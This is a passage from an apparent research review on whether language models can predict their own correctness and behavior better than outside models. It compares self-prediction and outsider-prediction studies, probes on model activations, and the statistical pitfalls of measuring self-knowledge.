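The predictors within each column can be compared directly because they learned from the same labels and took the same test. If a predictor used only the difficulty of the questions and past results, it shouldn't matter much which model it started from. A model should have an advantage in predicting itself if the predictor also used knowledge the model had retained.

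B had an advantage in predicting its own success. Starting from B gave an AUROC 0.0257 higher than starting from A, so B's parameters seem to have helped in a way that A could not make up for by training on B's record. A had almost no such advantage, since the AUROCs of the two predictors of A's success differed by 0.0002. The Brier scores show the same pattern: 0.1443 against 0.1582 for predicting B, and 0.1491 against 0.1497 for predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues got similar results when they considered only questions on which the models differed, and called the outcome "mixed but encouraging".

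It would be odd if only one of two such similar models had access to its own knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had proposed nearly the same test in an internal document, later published as *Self Awareness Taxonomy and Eval Suite Proposal*. In his example, two hypothetical models of similar size, trained on similar data, each predict their own success and the other's. If one model predicts itself better than it predicts the other, and better than the other predicts it, it probably has some form of introspection.

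Kadavath and colleagues' paper came out the day after he wrote this, and its results made him doubt his method. Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that one model would learn to introspect and the other wouldn't, so he preferred two other explanations. The data might be wrong, perhaps because the training was too short or had a bug. Or both models might be doing something other than introspection that is easier for B. For example, a model that has read more web text might be better at recognizing which topics are common on the web, and so better at predicting a model that learned from the web.

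There is another possibility, which is that both models have an advantage in predicting themselves but B is also a better starting point for any predictor. Suppose the advantage of predicting oneself is $s$ for both models, and B's general advantage is $g$. In the first column, these work against each other, and in the second they add up:

$$s - g = 0.0002, \qquad s + g = 0.0257.$$

The solution is $s \approx g \approx 0.013$, so A may have had the same small advantage as B, hidden by B's greater general ability. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) gives some support for the idea that general ability matters this much. It reports that Mistral models often predicted the correctness of LLaMA models' answers better than the LLaMA models did. But two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the fit is not evidence for this explanation.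 The numbers are equally compatible with an advantage of 0.0257 for B and none for A.

On any of these readings, the model-specific part is small. When trained on B's record, A predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.872 for B itself. A could therefore separate the questions B knew from those it didn't almost as well as B could, without having B's parameters. The largest model's score of 0.864 on trivia may likewise depend little on information available only to that model.

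### What the experiments left undecided

Kadavath and colleagues ran the two-model tests only at 12 billion parameters, so the tests don't show whether the model-specific part grows with size. It might, since larger models have more facts to track and more capacity to track them. But larger models also tend to be better at judging difficulty, which could explain all of the improvement in transfer.

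It is also unclear how much of the ability existed before the training. The finetuning adjusted the whole model, so it could have built a new link between what the model had retained and the value head. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training only a linear probe on the activations of unmodified models. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge tests. So some information about success is present without finetuning, although this doesn't establish that the information is specific to the model.

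Even if B's advantage is real, the experiments don't identify what B was using. It might be a signal that the model has stored the particular fact, or something less direct, such as how strongly the model favors one answer, right or wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, later found that such training can teach models to rely on how strongly they favor one answer when questions are unlike the training data. Kadavath and colleagues did find that P(IK) responded to articles placed before a question and to hints placed after it, so the prediction did not depend on the question's topic alone.

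Kadavath and colleagues list a more basic limitation. They write that "language model pretraining is a form of human imitation", and that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". They were most interested in cases where an advanced AI system knows something that contradicts or goes beyond what people know, but their experiments contain no such cases. TriviaQA marks an answer as right if it matches one that people have supplied, so a model that repeated a common misconception in the reference answers would get the label "I know", and a model that corrected it would get "I don't know".

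This limits what the experiments add to the argument about human writing. People already know the answers to all the questions and have written about many of them, so a model can predict fairly well whether it knows an answer by learning from human text which facts are common and which are obscure. A stricter test would use questions for which human writing gives no clue to how likely the model is to answer correctly.

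## Judging the question by difficulty that all models share

A model could predict its own success fairly well by knowing only which questions are generally hard and roughly how hard a question it can handle. It could say "I know" to every question below that threshold and "I don't know" to every question above it. Under this explanation, all models rank questions in about the same order of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. A model could learn its threshold, a single number, from post-training or from text about similar models, without any information about which particular facts it has retained.

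### An example with 100 questions

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. A judge knows how hard each question is for the two models together but can't tell the models apart.

| Questions | Number | A | B | Judge's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 50 | Right | Right | 100% |
| Disputed, only A right | 10 | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Disputed, only B right | 10 | Wrong | Right | 50% |
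| Hard for both | 30 | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

A gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, which makes 2,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The judge gives the 50 easy questions higher confidence than all 40 that A got wrong, so it orders those 2,000 pairs correctly. It also gives the ten questions that only A got right higher confidence than the 30 hard ones, which adds 300 correct pairs. Those ten tie with the ten that only B got right, and the 100 ties count as 50. The judge's AUROC for predicting A's success is therefore 2,350 / 2,400, or 0.98. On the 20 questions that only one model got right, taken alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

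The judge is also perfectly calibrated, since A gets half of the disputed questions right. Knowing exactly which questions A could answer would raise the AUROC only from 0.98 to 1 overall, but from 0.5 to 1 on the disputed questions. When the overall AUROC is already high, knowledge about A in particular can raise it very little.

How well the judge does depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. In the example, A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.58, which is higher than usual. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and found that two models' errors on the false claims had an average correlation of about 0.25. If A and B were still right 60% of the time but their errors had a correlation of 0.25, they would agree on 42 right answers and 22 wrong ones and disagree on the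 other 36 questions. The judge's AUROC would still be 0.93.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both missed a question on HELM, a large collection of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company.

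### How much the question gives away

The judge in the example knows the shared difficulty of every question exactly, but a real model has to estimate it from the wording. Several results suggest that the wording provides much of the information needed.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and familiarity with unusual material. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. Simple classifiers then predicted the success of 15 language models using only these ratings and one more for how hard the answer is to guess. The AUROC averaged 0.84, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. It was 0.81 on tasks the classifiers had not trained on and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

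These classifiers had no access to a model's activations or its answer to the question at hand. But each was trained on a single model's record of successes and failures, so it could learn that model's strong and weak areas as well as general difficulty. The collection also mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones, which makes right answers easier to predict than within a single set of trivia questions.

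Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for such clues in the short factual questions that researchers use to test models' self-knowledge. They describe three main ones:

- **Topic.** A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so a predictor can succeed by recognizing the topic.
- **Question type.** LLaMA-3-8B, the model they studied most, got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right in one dataset, called Mintaka, but only 40% of the questions that asked for a number.
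- **Incomplete answer keys.** One dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, so a predictor can learn that questions about people's fields of work usually end in a "wrong" answer.

Some tests measure only difficulty that all models share. The SelfAware dataset tests whether models can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Seo and colleagues point out that the correct label is the same for a small model, a large model and a person, so the test measures reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

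To estimate the combined effect of these clues, they trained a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using the question's representation from a small text encoder called sBERT. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT can represent what a question is about but is too small to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. They then trained a probe on LLaMA-3-8B's own activations, recorded before it answered, and attributed the probe's advantage over the classifier to information about the model.

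| Test questions | From the question alone | From the model's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, as above and on new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |

On ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, a tiny program achieved most of the probe's apparent success with almost no information about LLaMA-3-8B beyond its past results. Both predictors did much worse on test questions from topics absent from the training data, as we would expect if both had relied on the average success rate in each topic.

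The subtraction gives only a rough estimate because AUROC scores aren't additive. In the 100-question example, perfect knowledge of A adds only 0.02 to the judge's score, even though it settles every disputed question. The difference on ParaRel may have doubled on new topics partly because the question-only score was lower, leaving more room for improvement. Seo and colleagues instead think the probe relies more on information about the model when the shortcuts are gone.

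There is also a bias in the other direction. The small encoder can recognize that a question asks about a football player, but it probably can't tell a famous player from an obscure one, while LLaMA-3-8B often can. A player's fame is a clue to general difficulty, since other large models could use it too. The last column of the table may therefore count LLaMA-3-8B's better sense of which questions are hard as self-knowledge.

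### Twenty models on one scale

If the threshold explanation is right, models should differ in how often they answer yes but not in which questions they rate as easier. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this with 20 models from seven developers. "Individuated" metacognition here means a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, better than a signal shared by all models would allow.

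Moran and Whiting used six benchmarks covering general facts, academic subjects, legal contracts, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. The most relevant for factual knowledge is SQuAD, a set of human-written questions about Wikipedia passages. They removed the passages and asked each model, at temperature zero, whether it thought it could answer correctly without more information. The model wrote a brief explanation and then "true" or "false". Separately, they had it answer the question.

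Ordinary correlation is a poor way to compare such judgments because it depends on how often each model answers yes. Suppose one model answers yes to 80% of the questions and another answers yes to 40%, all of which are among the first model's 80%. The two models could rank the questions identically by difficulty, but the correlation between their answers would be only 0.41.

Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that behind each yes or no is a hidden level of confidence that follows a bell curve, and that the model says yes when this level exceeds its threshold. If $h$ and $k$ are the thresholds that reproduce how often each model said yes, the correlation $\rho$ is the one that satisfies

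$$P(\text{both say yes}) = \int_{h}^{\infty}\int_{k}^{\infty} \phi_2(z_1, z_2; \rho)\, dz_1\, dz_2,$$

where $\phi_2$ is the joint bell curve for the two hidden levels. In the example just given, $\rho$ is 1.

Moran and Whiting calculated this for every pair of models, then used factor analysis to find the single scale, or first factor, that explains the most variation in hidden confidence. The first factor would account for 100% of the variance if all 20 models had the same hidden confidence, while each factor would account for about 5%, apart from noise, if their confidence were unrelated.

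They did the same with the models' right and wrong answers. They then scored every question on the first confidence factor and the first performance factor, and correlated the two scores. They repeated this on contested questions, meaning those where between 10% and 90% of the models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes.

| Benchmark | Confidence variance on first factor | On second factor | Correlation with performance, all questions | Contested questions |
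|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |

The mathematics and programming data violated the bell-curve assumption, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

The large first factor on SQuAD is consistent with both the threshold explanation and perfect self-knowledge. If every model said yes to exactly the questions it could answer, the confidence data would be identical to the performance data, whose first factor explains about 68% of the variance. Models mostly know the same things, so accurate reports of what they know would also mostly agree. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that a single shared scale could be the right structure for confidence.

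The smaller factors are also hard to interpret. Moran and Whiting argue that the second factor on SQuAD is partly an artifact of models that say yes or no to nearly everything, since their correlations with other models are noisy. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives an example of how misleading such factors can be. In the right and wrong answers of 24 models to 500 multiple-choice questions, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Little was left after Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every position. But this test would also have missed most real patterns of moderate size, since it detected a simulated second skill half as strong as the first in only about a fifth of trials.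 A fact that only one model has retained would not produce a common factor at all.

The drop from 0.591 to 0.230 is more informative, because it means the models' shared sense of difficulty was accurate mainly on questions that nearly all of them answered correctly or nearly all of them missed. Some drop is expected, since removing the extremes usually lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same throughout. But a correlation of 0.230 accounts for only about 5% of the variance. Moran and Whiting think confidence on contested questions follows surface features such as length and vocabulary, which are poor guides to what models can answer.

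In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 21 models rated how hard exam questions would be for students, and their ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results. The ratings were also poor at predicting which questions the models themselves would miss, with an average AUROC of 0.56. The models had been asked about students and had seen the correct answers, so this wasn't a test of self-knowledge. But the results are another example of models sharing an inaccurate view of difficulty, whereas the judge in the 100-question example has an accurate one.

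### Whether the more confident model is more often right

To look for self-knowledge beyond the shared scale, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they recorded which model, if either, was more confident and which, if either, performed better. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always performs better, 0 if relative confidence and performance are unrelated, and −1 if the more confident model always performs worse. They call this pairwise calibration, although it measures discrimination.

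In the 100-question example, suppose A answers yes to the easy and the disputed questions, while B answers yes only to the easy ones. A is more confident on all 20 disputed questions but is right on only 10 of them, so tau is 0. If each model instead answered yes to exactly the questions it gets right, tau would be 1.

A positive tau doesn't always indicate self-knowledge about particular questions. If A could answer all 20 disputed questions and B none of them, the same answers as before, with A saying yes to 70 questions and B to 50, would give a tau of 1. But each model would only have applied a threshold that matched its overall ability. Models of equal accuracy are a fairer test because their tau can't come from a difference in overall ability.

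On SQuAD, the average tau was 0.037, which was small but more than chance would produce. It disappeared as Moran and Whiting restricted the comparison to models of increasingly similar accuracy. The same happened on every other benchmark except one set of competition mathematics problems, where some models solved the problem before judging whether they could.

They also calculated what tau would be if the models' self-knowledge had nothing in common. They shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept each judgment paired with that model's result on the same question. Each model's confidence still predicted its own success as well as before, but the two models no longer found the same questions hard. Tau was clearly higher than in the real data, so most of what made the models' confidence accurate was something they shared. This shared part disappears when one model's judgments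 are compared with another's.

A further test compared one model's opinion of its own ability with the average of all the models' opinions of theirs. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times, at temperature 1, whether it could answer each SQuAD question. The share of times it said yes predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622. Averaging one self-judgment from each model predicted Haiku's success better, at 0.750. For GPT-4o, the figures were much closer, 0.731 and 0.751. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average over many models, so a model could lose this comparison even if it had some private information about itself.

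### How much a null result rules out

These results are evidence that models' yes-or-no reports contain little information about what each model in particular knows. They are weaker evidence about what the models could report on a finer scale or what their activations contain.

A yes or no answer at temperature zero hides differences in degree. If A were 80% confident on the disputed questions it gets right and 60% confident on those it gets wrong, it would say yes to all of them, and tau would not reflect the difference. Moran and Whiting chose this format because not every developer reveals token probabilities and because models use percentages differently. Asking 20 times recovers some of the differences in degree, but they did this for only one or two models on each benchmark and did not use the results to compare models on disputed questions.

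The effect could also be real but small. The two models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict their own success were only about six percentage points more confident on the disputed questions they got right than on those they got wrong. If two models said yes with the probabilities those predictors gave, exactly one was right on 20% of the questions, and their yes-or-no judgments differed on 30%, tau would be about 0.05 by a rough calculation. So the SQuAD result rules out strong self-knowledge in these judgments more convincingly than it rules out an advantage of the size found in 2022.

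Another problem is that many SQuAD questions made sense only alongside their passage. Without it, a question like "How many people attended the ceremony?" has no definite answer, and a model that says it can't answer may be responding to the missing context rather than a gap in its knowledge. If most models say they can't answer such questions and then fail them, this raises the agreement between the confidence and performance factors. If a few models guess which ceremony is meant, their success depends on luck, and this lowers tau. Moran and Whiting list ambiguous and unanswerable questions among their limitations and note that removing the context probably made the problem worse.

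Models may also have information they don't use when they judge themselves. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the model's explanation, such as hedges and text length. On the academic questions, it predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o's own repeated judgments. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's judgments did better than the classifier. The classifier learned from records of right and wrong answers, so its success shows that the text contained useful clues, but these could again reflect general difficulty.

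The activations may contain still more information, including the modest model-specific advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' linear probes also predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Neither result conflicts with Moran and Whiting's, because a model can have an internal signal without using it in what it writes. Moran and Whiting limit their conclusion to stated yes-or-no judgments.

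Seo and colleagues found one internal measure that did not seem to depend on recognizing the topic. They told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this average predicted success with an AUROC of 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888. On new topics, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.703, while the one-word measure's rose to 0.731. Because a single number can encode little about a question's topic, they consider the measure closer to pure information about the model. It could still reflect shared difficulty, because other models may also spread their probability over many answers when a question is hard.

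Difficulty also seems to explain models' behavior less well than their confidence does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyzes 11,000 trials on factual questions in which a model had instructions about how confident it should be. A statistical model of its behavior that used only the instructed threshold had a fit of 0.105 (higher is better). Adding question difficulty raised the fit to 0.141, and adding the language model's confidence instead raised it to 0.241. Adding difficulty after confidence raised it by only 0.001. This suggests that the confidence reflected more than that difficulty measure, though not that it was accurate or specific to the model.

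Another way to control for difficulty is to compare two attempts at the same question by the same model. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a small model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic problems. On a second set of questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's token probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe. But when given one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which the question's difficulty can't explain. The probe may have detected how a particular attempt was going rather than what the model knew beforehand. Much of the information was visible in the text, since a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

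## Comparing a model's self-predictions with an outsider's

Later researchers repeated the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues made with models A and B. A target model predicts its own success, and an outsider model predicts the target's success after training on the same record. This comparison also controls for difficulty. If the target predicts better, it probably has privileged access to its own state.

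### When the outsider is the better predictor

A model can have privileged access to what it knows and still predict its own performance less accurately than a stronger outsider, because the outsider may have a better sense of which facts are obscure.

A stronger outsider has a further advantage if the predictors also see the target's answer. If the target answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an outsider that has learned it is Canberra can mark the answer wrong without any other information about the target. The target is less able to do this because it would check the answer against the same false information that produced it.

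One remedy is to run the test in both directions. If each model predicts itself better than the other predicts it, greater general ability can't be the reason, since it would favor the same model both times. Another remedy is to limit the outsider's resources. Song and colleagues define privileged access by comparing a model only with outsiders that use no more computation than it does, so losing to a much larger outsider would not show that the model lacks privileged access.

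### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, took two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and finetuned each to predict its own success and the other's on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The predictor saw either the question alone or the question and the full response from the model whose success it was predicting.

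| Predictor and target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

When the response was visible, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%. The same effect appears within a single model family. Gemma3-4B correctly judged its own answers 68.7% of the time, while the larger Gemma3-27B correctly judged those answers 83.1% of the time. These results show which model knows more about the exam subjects, but provide little evidence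 about whether a model has access to its own state.

The question-only version is fairer because the predictor has no answer to check. In this version, the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6%, and they also predicted Qwen's success about equally well. Xiao and colleagues argue that if each model had private knowledge of its own competence, it should have predicted its own success better than the other model did. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are correct.

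The accuracy figures are weak support for this conclusion. Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that said "right" every time would also score about 78%. The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen's was higher than Llama's by 0.031 at predicting Qwen and by 0.006 at predicting Llama. We can split these differences into a self-advantage $s$ and a general advantage $g$ for Qwen, as with Kadavath and colleagues' models:

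$$s + g = 0.031, \qquad s - g = -0.006.$$

This gives $s \approx 0.013$, the same as the estimate from the 2022 experiment. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested gives 0.009 and 0.005. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so none of these estimates is good evidence of a self-advantage. But they don't rule out an advantage as small as the one Kadavath and colleagues may have found.

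Finetuning might also have hidden an advantage the models previously had in predicting themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared five smaller models without finetuning them, each predicting itself and the other four. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but it was worse at predicting itself (AUROC 0.794) than at predicting any of the others. General ability again mattered more than whether a model was predicting itself.

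Xiao and colleagues think predicting correctness is mostly a skill that models can learn from records of past answers, including other models' answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on its own record, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835. Training it on the records of eight models, including its own, raised the AUROC to 0.867. The predictor saw the responses in both cases, so part of what it learned was how to spot a wrong answer. Still, the other seven models' records would help little if the task depended mainly on information available only to Qwen3-8B.

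Blandfort and Pawar found that an outsider can also use a model's history to predict its behavior better than the model can. They gave each model a history of its own measured behavior and asked it to predict its behavior on new tests. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the results. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories, reached 0.28.

### Questions on which the models disagree

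Xiao and colleagues scored their predictors on every test question, including the many that both models get right or both get wrong. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that including these questions obscured a real self-advantage. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three datasets that test factual knowledge (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

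They then gave each question to all three models and recorded each model's activations at the question's last token, before any answer. For each target, they trained one linear probe on its own activations and outside probes on the activations of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. They trained all the probes for a target to predict whether it had answered correctly. The self-advantage is the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over the network's layers.

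On the full test sets, the researchers found no general advantage in predicting a model from its own activations. Gemma's own probe beat the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they seem to contain better information about questions in general.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Activations showing that Llama knows an answer are therefore also good evidence that Qwen knows it, so an outside probe could match a self-probe even if both models had private information. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on the disagreement subset, where only one of the two models was right. For Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA, this left 2,320 of 10,000 questions.

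The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and tested them only on the disputed ones, where the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong. If the outside probe had been trained only on disputed questions, it could have detected from the outsider's activations whether the outsider was right, and then predicted the opposite for the target. It would have scored well without any information about the target's own state.

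On these questions, the self-probe beat the outside probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. The table shows the differences in AUROC from a version of the experiment that added a larger outside model, Qwen-3-32B.

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
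| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.032 | −0.012 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.016 | −0.007 | 0.015 |

Ashuach and colleagues summarize the advantage on disputed facts as about 5%. This figure is the share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

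For Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.534. The difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score of 1. This does not mean that the self-probe was right about 6.8% more questions.

The self-probes were also poor predictors in absolute terms. The published differences and percentages imply AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 on disputed facts. Using the best layer instead of the average raises this only to between 0.53 and 0.59. Small nonlinear probes gave similar results. The detected signal was faint, though the activations may contain more information than either kind of probe extracted.

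Some of the difference may also come from the outside probe doing badly. During training, the outside probe can learn that the target usually knows what the outsider knows. This rule gives the wrong prediction on every disputed question, which can lower the probe's score. The rule works only if the outsider's activations carry information about what the outsider knows, so the difference is still evidence that models carry information about their own knowledge. But the difference can overstate how much a target's own activations reveal about the target.

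Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that disputed questions tend to be borderline cases, unlike the rest of the training data, and the self-probe might handle this difference better for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. The researchers reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, but the outside probes lost more. This reply assumes that the difference would affect both kinds of probe alike, which is the point in dispute.

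The results for individual layers are stronger evidence against the idea that self-probes simply cope better with unusual questions. The self-advantage was near zero in the early layers, which mostly represent the wording of the question. It became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and then grew. If self-probes were just better at handling unusual questions, we might expect some advantage in the early layers too. An advantage that grows with depth fits the explanation that the model is retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a stored fact.

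Mathematics showed no such pattern. On MATH, the difference was close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the outside probes were usually ahead, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Another possible reason is that they recorded the activations before the model began calculating. Nakkiran and colleagues' account of calibration suggests that a model can barely predict at that stage which answer it will reach.

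It is less clear what the probes detect in factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's activations for these lists. The probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the full factual test sets. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how familiar the model is with the people and things in a question, and other models will be familiar with many of them too.

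A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct may also be detecting whether the model judges it correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which a model confidently endorsed its wrong answer or rejected its right one. Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones usually scored the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu recorded the activations after the answer, so the result may not carry over to probes that use activations from the question alone. But it shows how a probe could find information that is specific to one model yet doesn't indicate whether that model is right.

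### Models predicting their own behavior

The self-advantage was much larger when Binder and colleagues asked models about their behavior instead of their knowledge. In one of their examples, a model has to continue a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount". A separate prompt asks the model what the second character of its output would be if it were given that opening. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Other prompts ask whether its output would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

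Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. Binder and colleagues finetuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior and tested them on kinds of tasks not in the training data. They then trained other models on the same number of examples of the first models' behavior.

| Target | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of the outsider |
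|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, by an average of about 15 percentage points, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o also doesn't seem to have needed more examples of Llama's behavior, since its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000.

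The training examples recorded only the target's most likely behavior, but the trained models' self-predictions also reflected how likely that behavior was and what the second and third most likely alternatives were. In one set of tests on Llama, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

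In another experiment, Binder and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior, then changed that behavior by finetuning the model on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The finetuning data included no questions about the model's own behavior. Where its behavior had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model was relying only on a learned record of its past behavior.

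The ability was limited. GPT-3.5's self-advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. The models could not beat the most-common-answer rule on properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction training did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one task that closely resembled the training.

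### Comparing a model with a near-copy

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and this alone could make it look introspective. If Llama and GPT-4o judge sentences differently, Llama's answers will match Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o's answers do, even if Llama doesn't introspect. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) make this criticism of Binder and colleagues' experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, and argue that the outsider should be as similar to the target as possible.

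The study tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the study measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The other comes from asking the model a question, such as which sentence is better English. The study then correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

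If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested this on the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The correlations were all weak, at most 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, had the same result, even on random strings of words with no correct continuation.

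This is a stricter control than Binder and colleagues used, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train the models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. Similarity could explain part of Binder and colleagues' 15-point advantage, since they had no near-copy to compare with. It is a weaker explanation for why the self-predictions changed when the models' behavior did. In Lindsey's interpretation, the two studies together show that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, but the studies do not show that models are aware of their own processing.

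In the disagreement subset, even a near-copy of the target would differ from it on every question, because one model is right and the other is wrong. So similarity in other respects can't explain why the target's activations predict its success better. This is a reason to give some weight to Ashuach and colleagues' result on factual questions, though it is small.

Later tests of behavior have been mixed:

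- *Without finetuning.* In *Me, Myself, and π*, models estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better, on average, than other models did. The average covers dissimilar outsiders, so the objection about similarity applies.
- *Explanations.* *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped others predict that behavior better than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Some of the models could draw on their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in a family of models that doesn't produce any.
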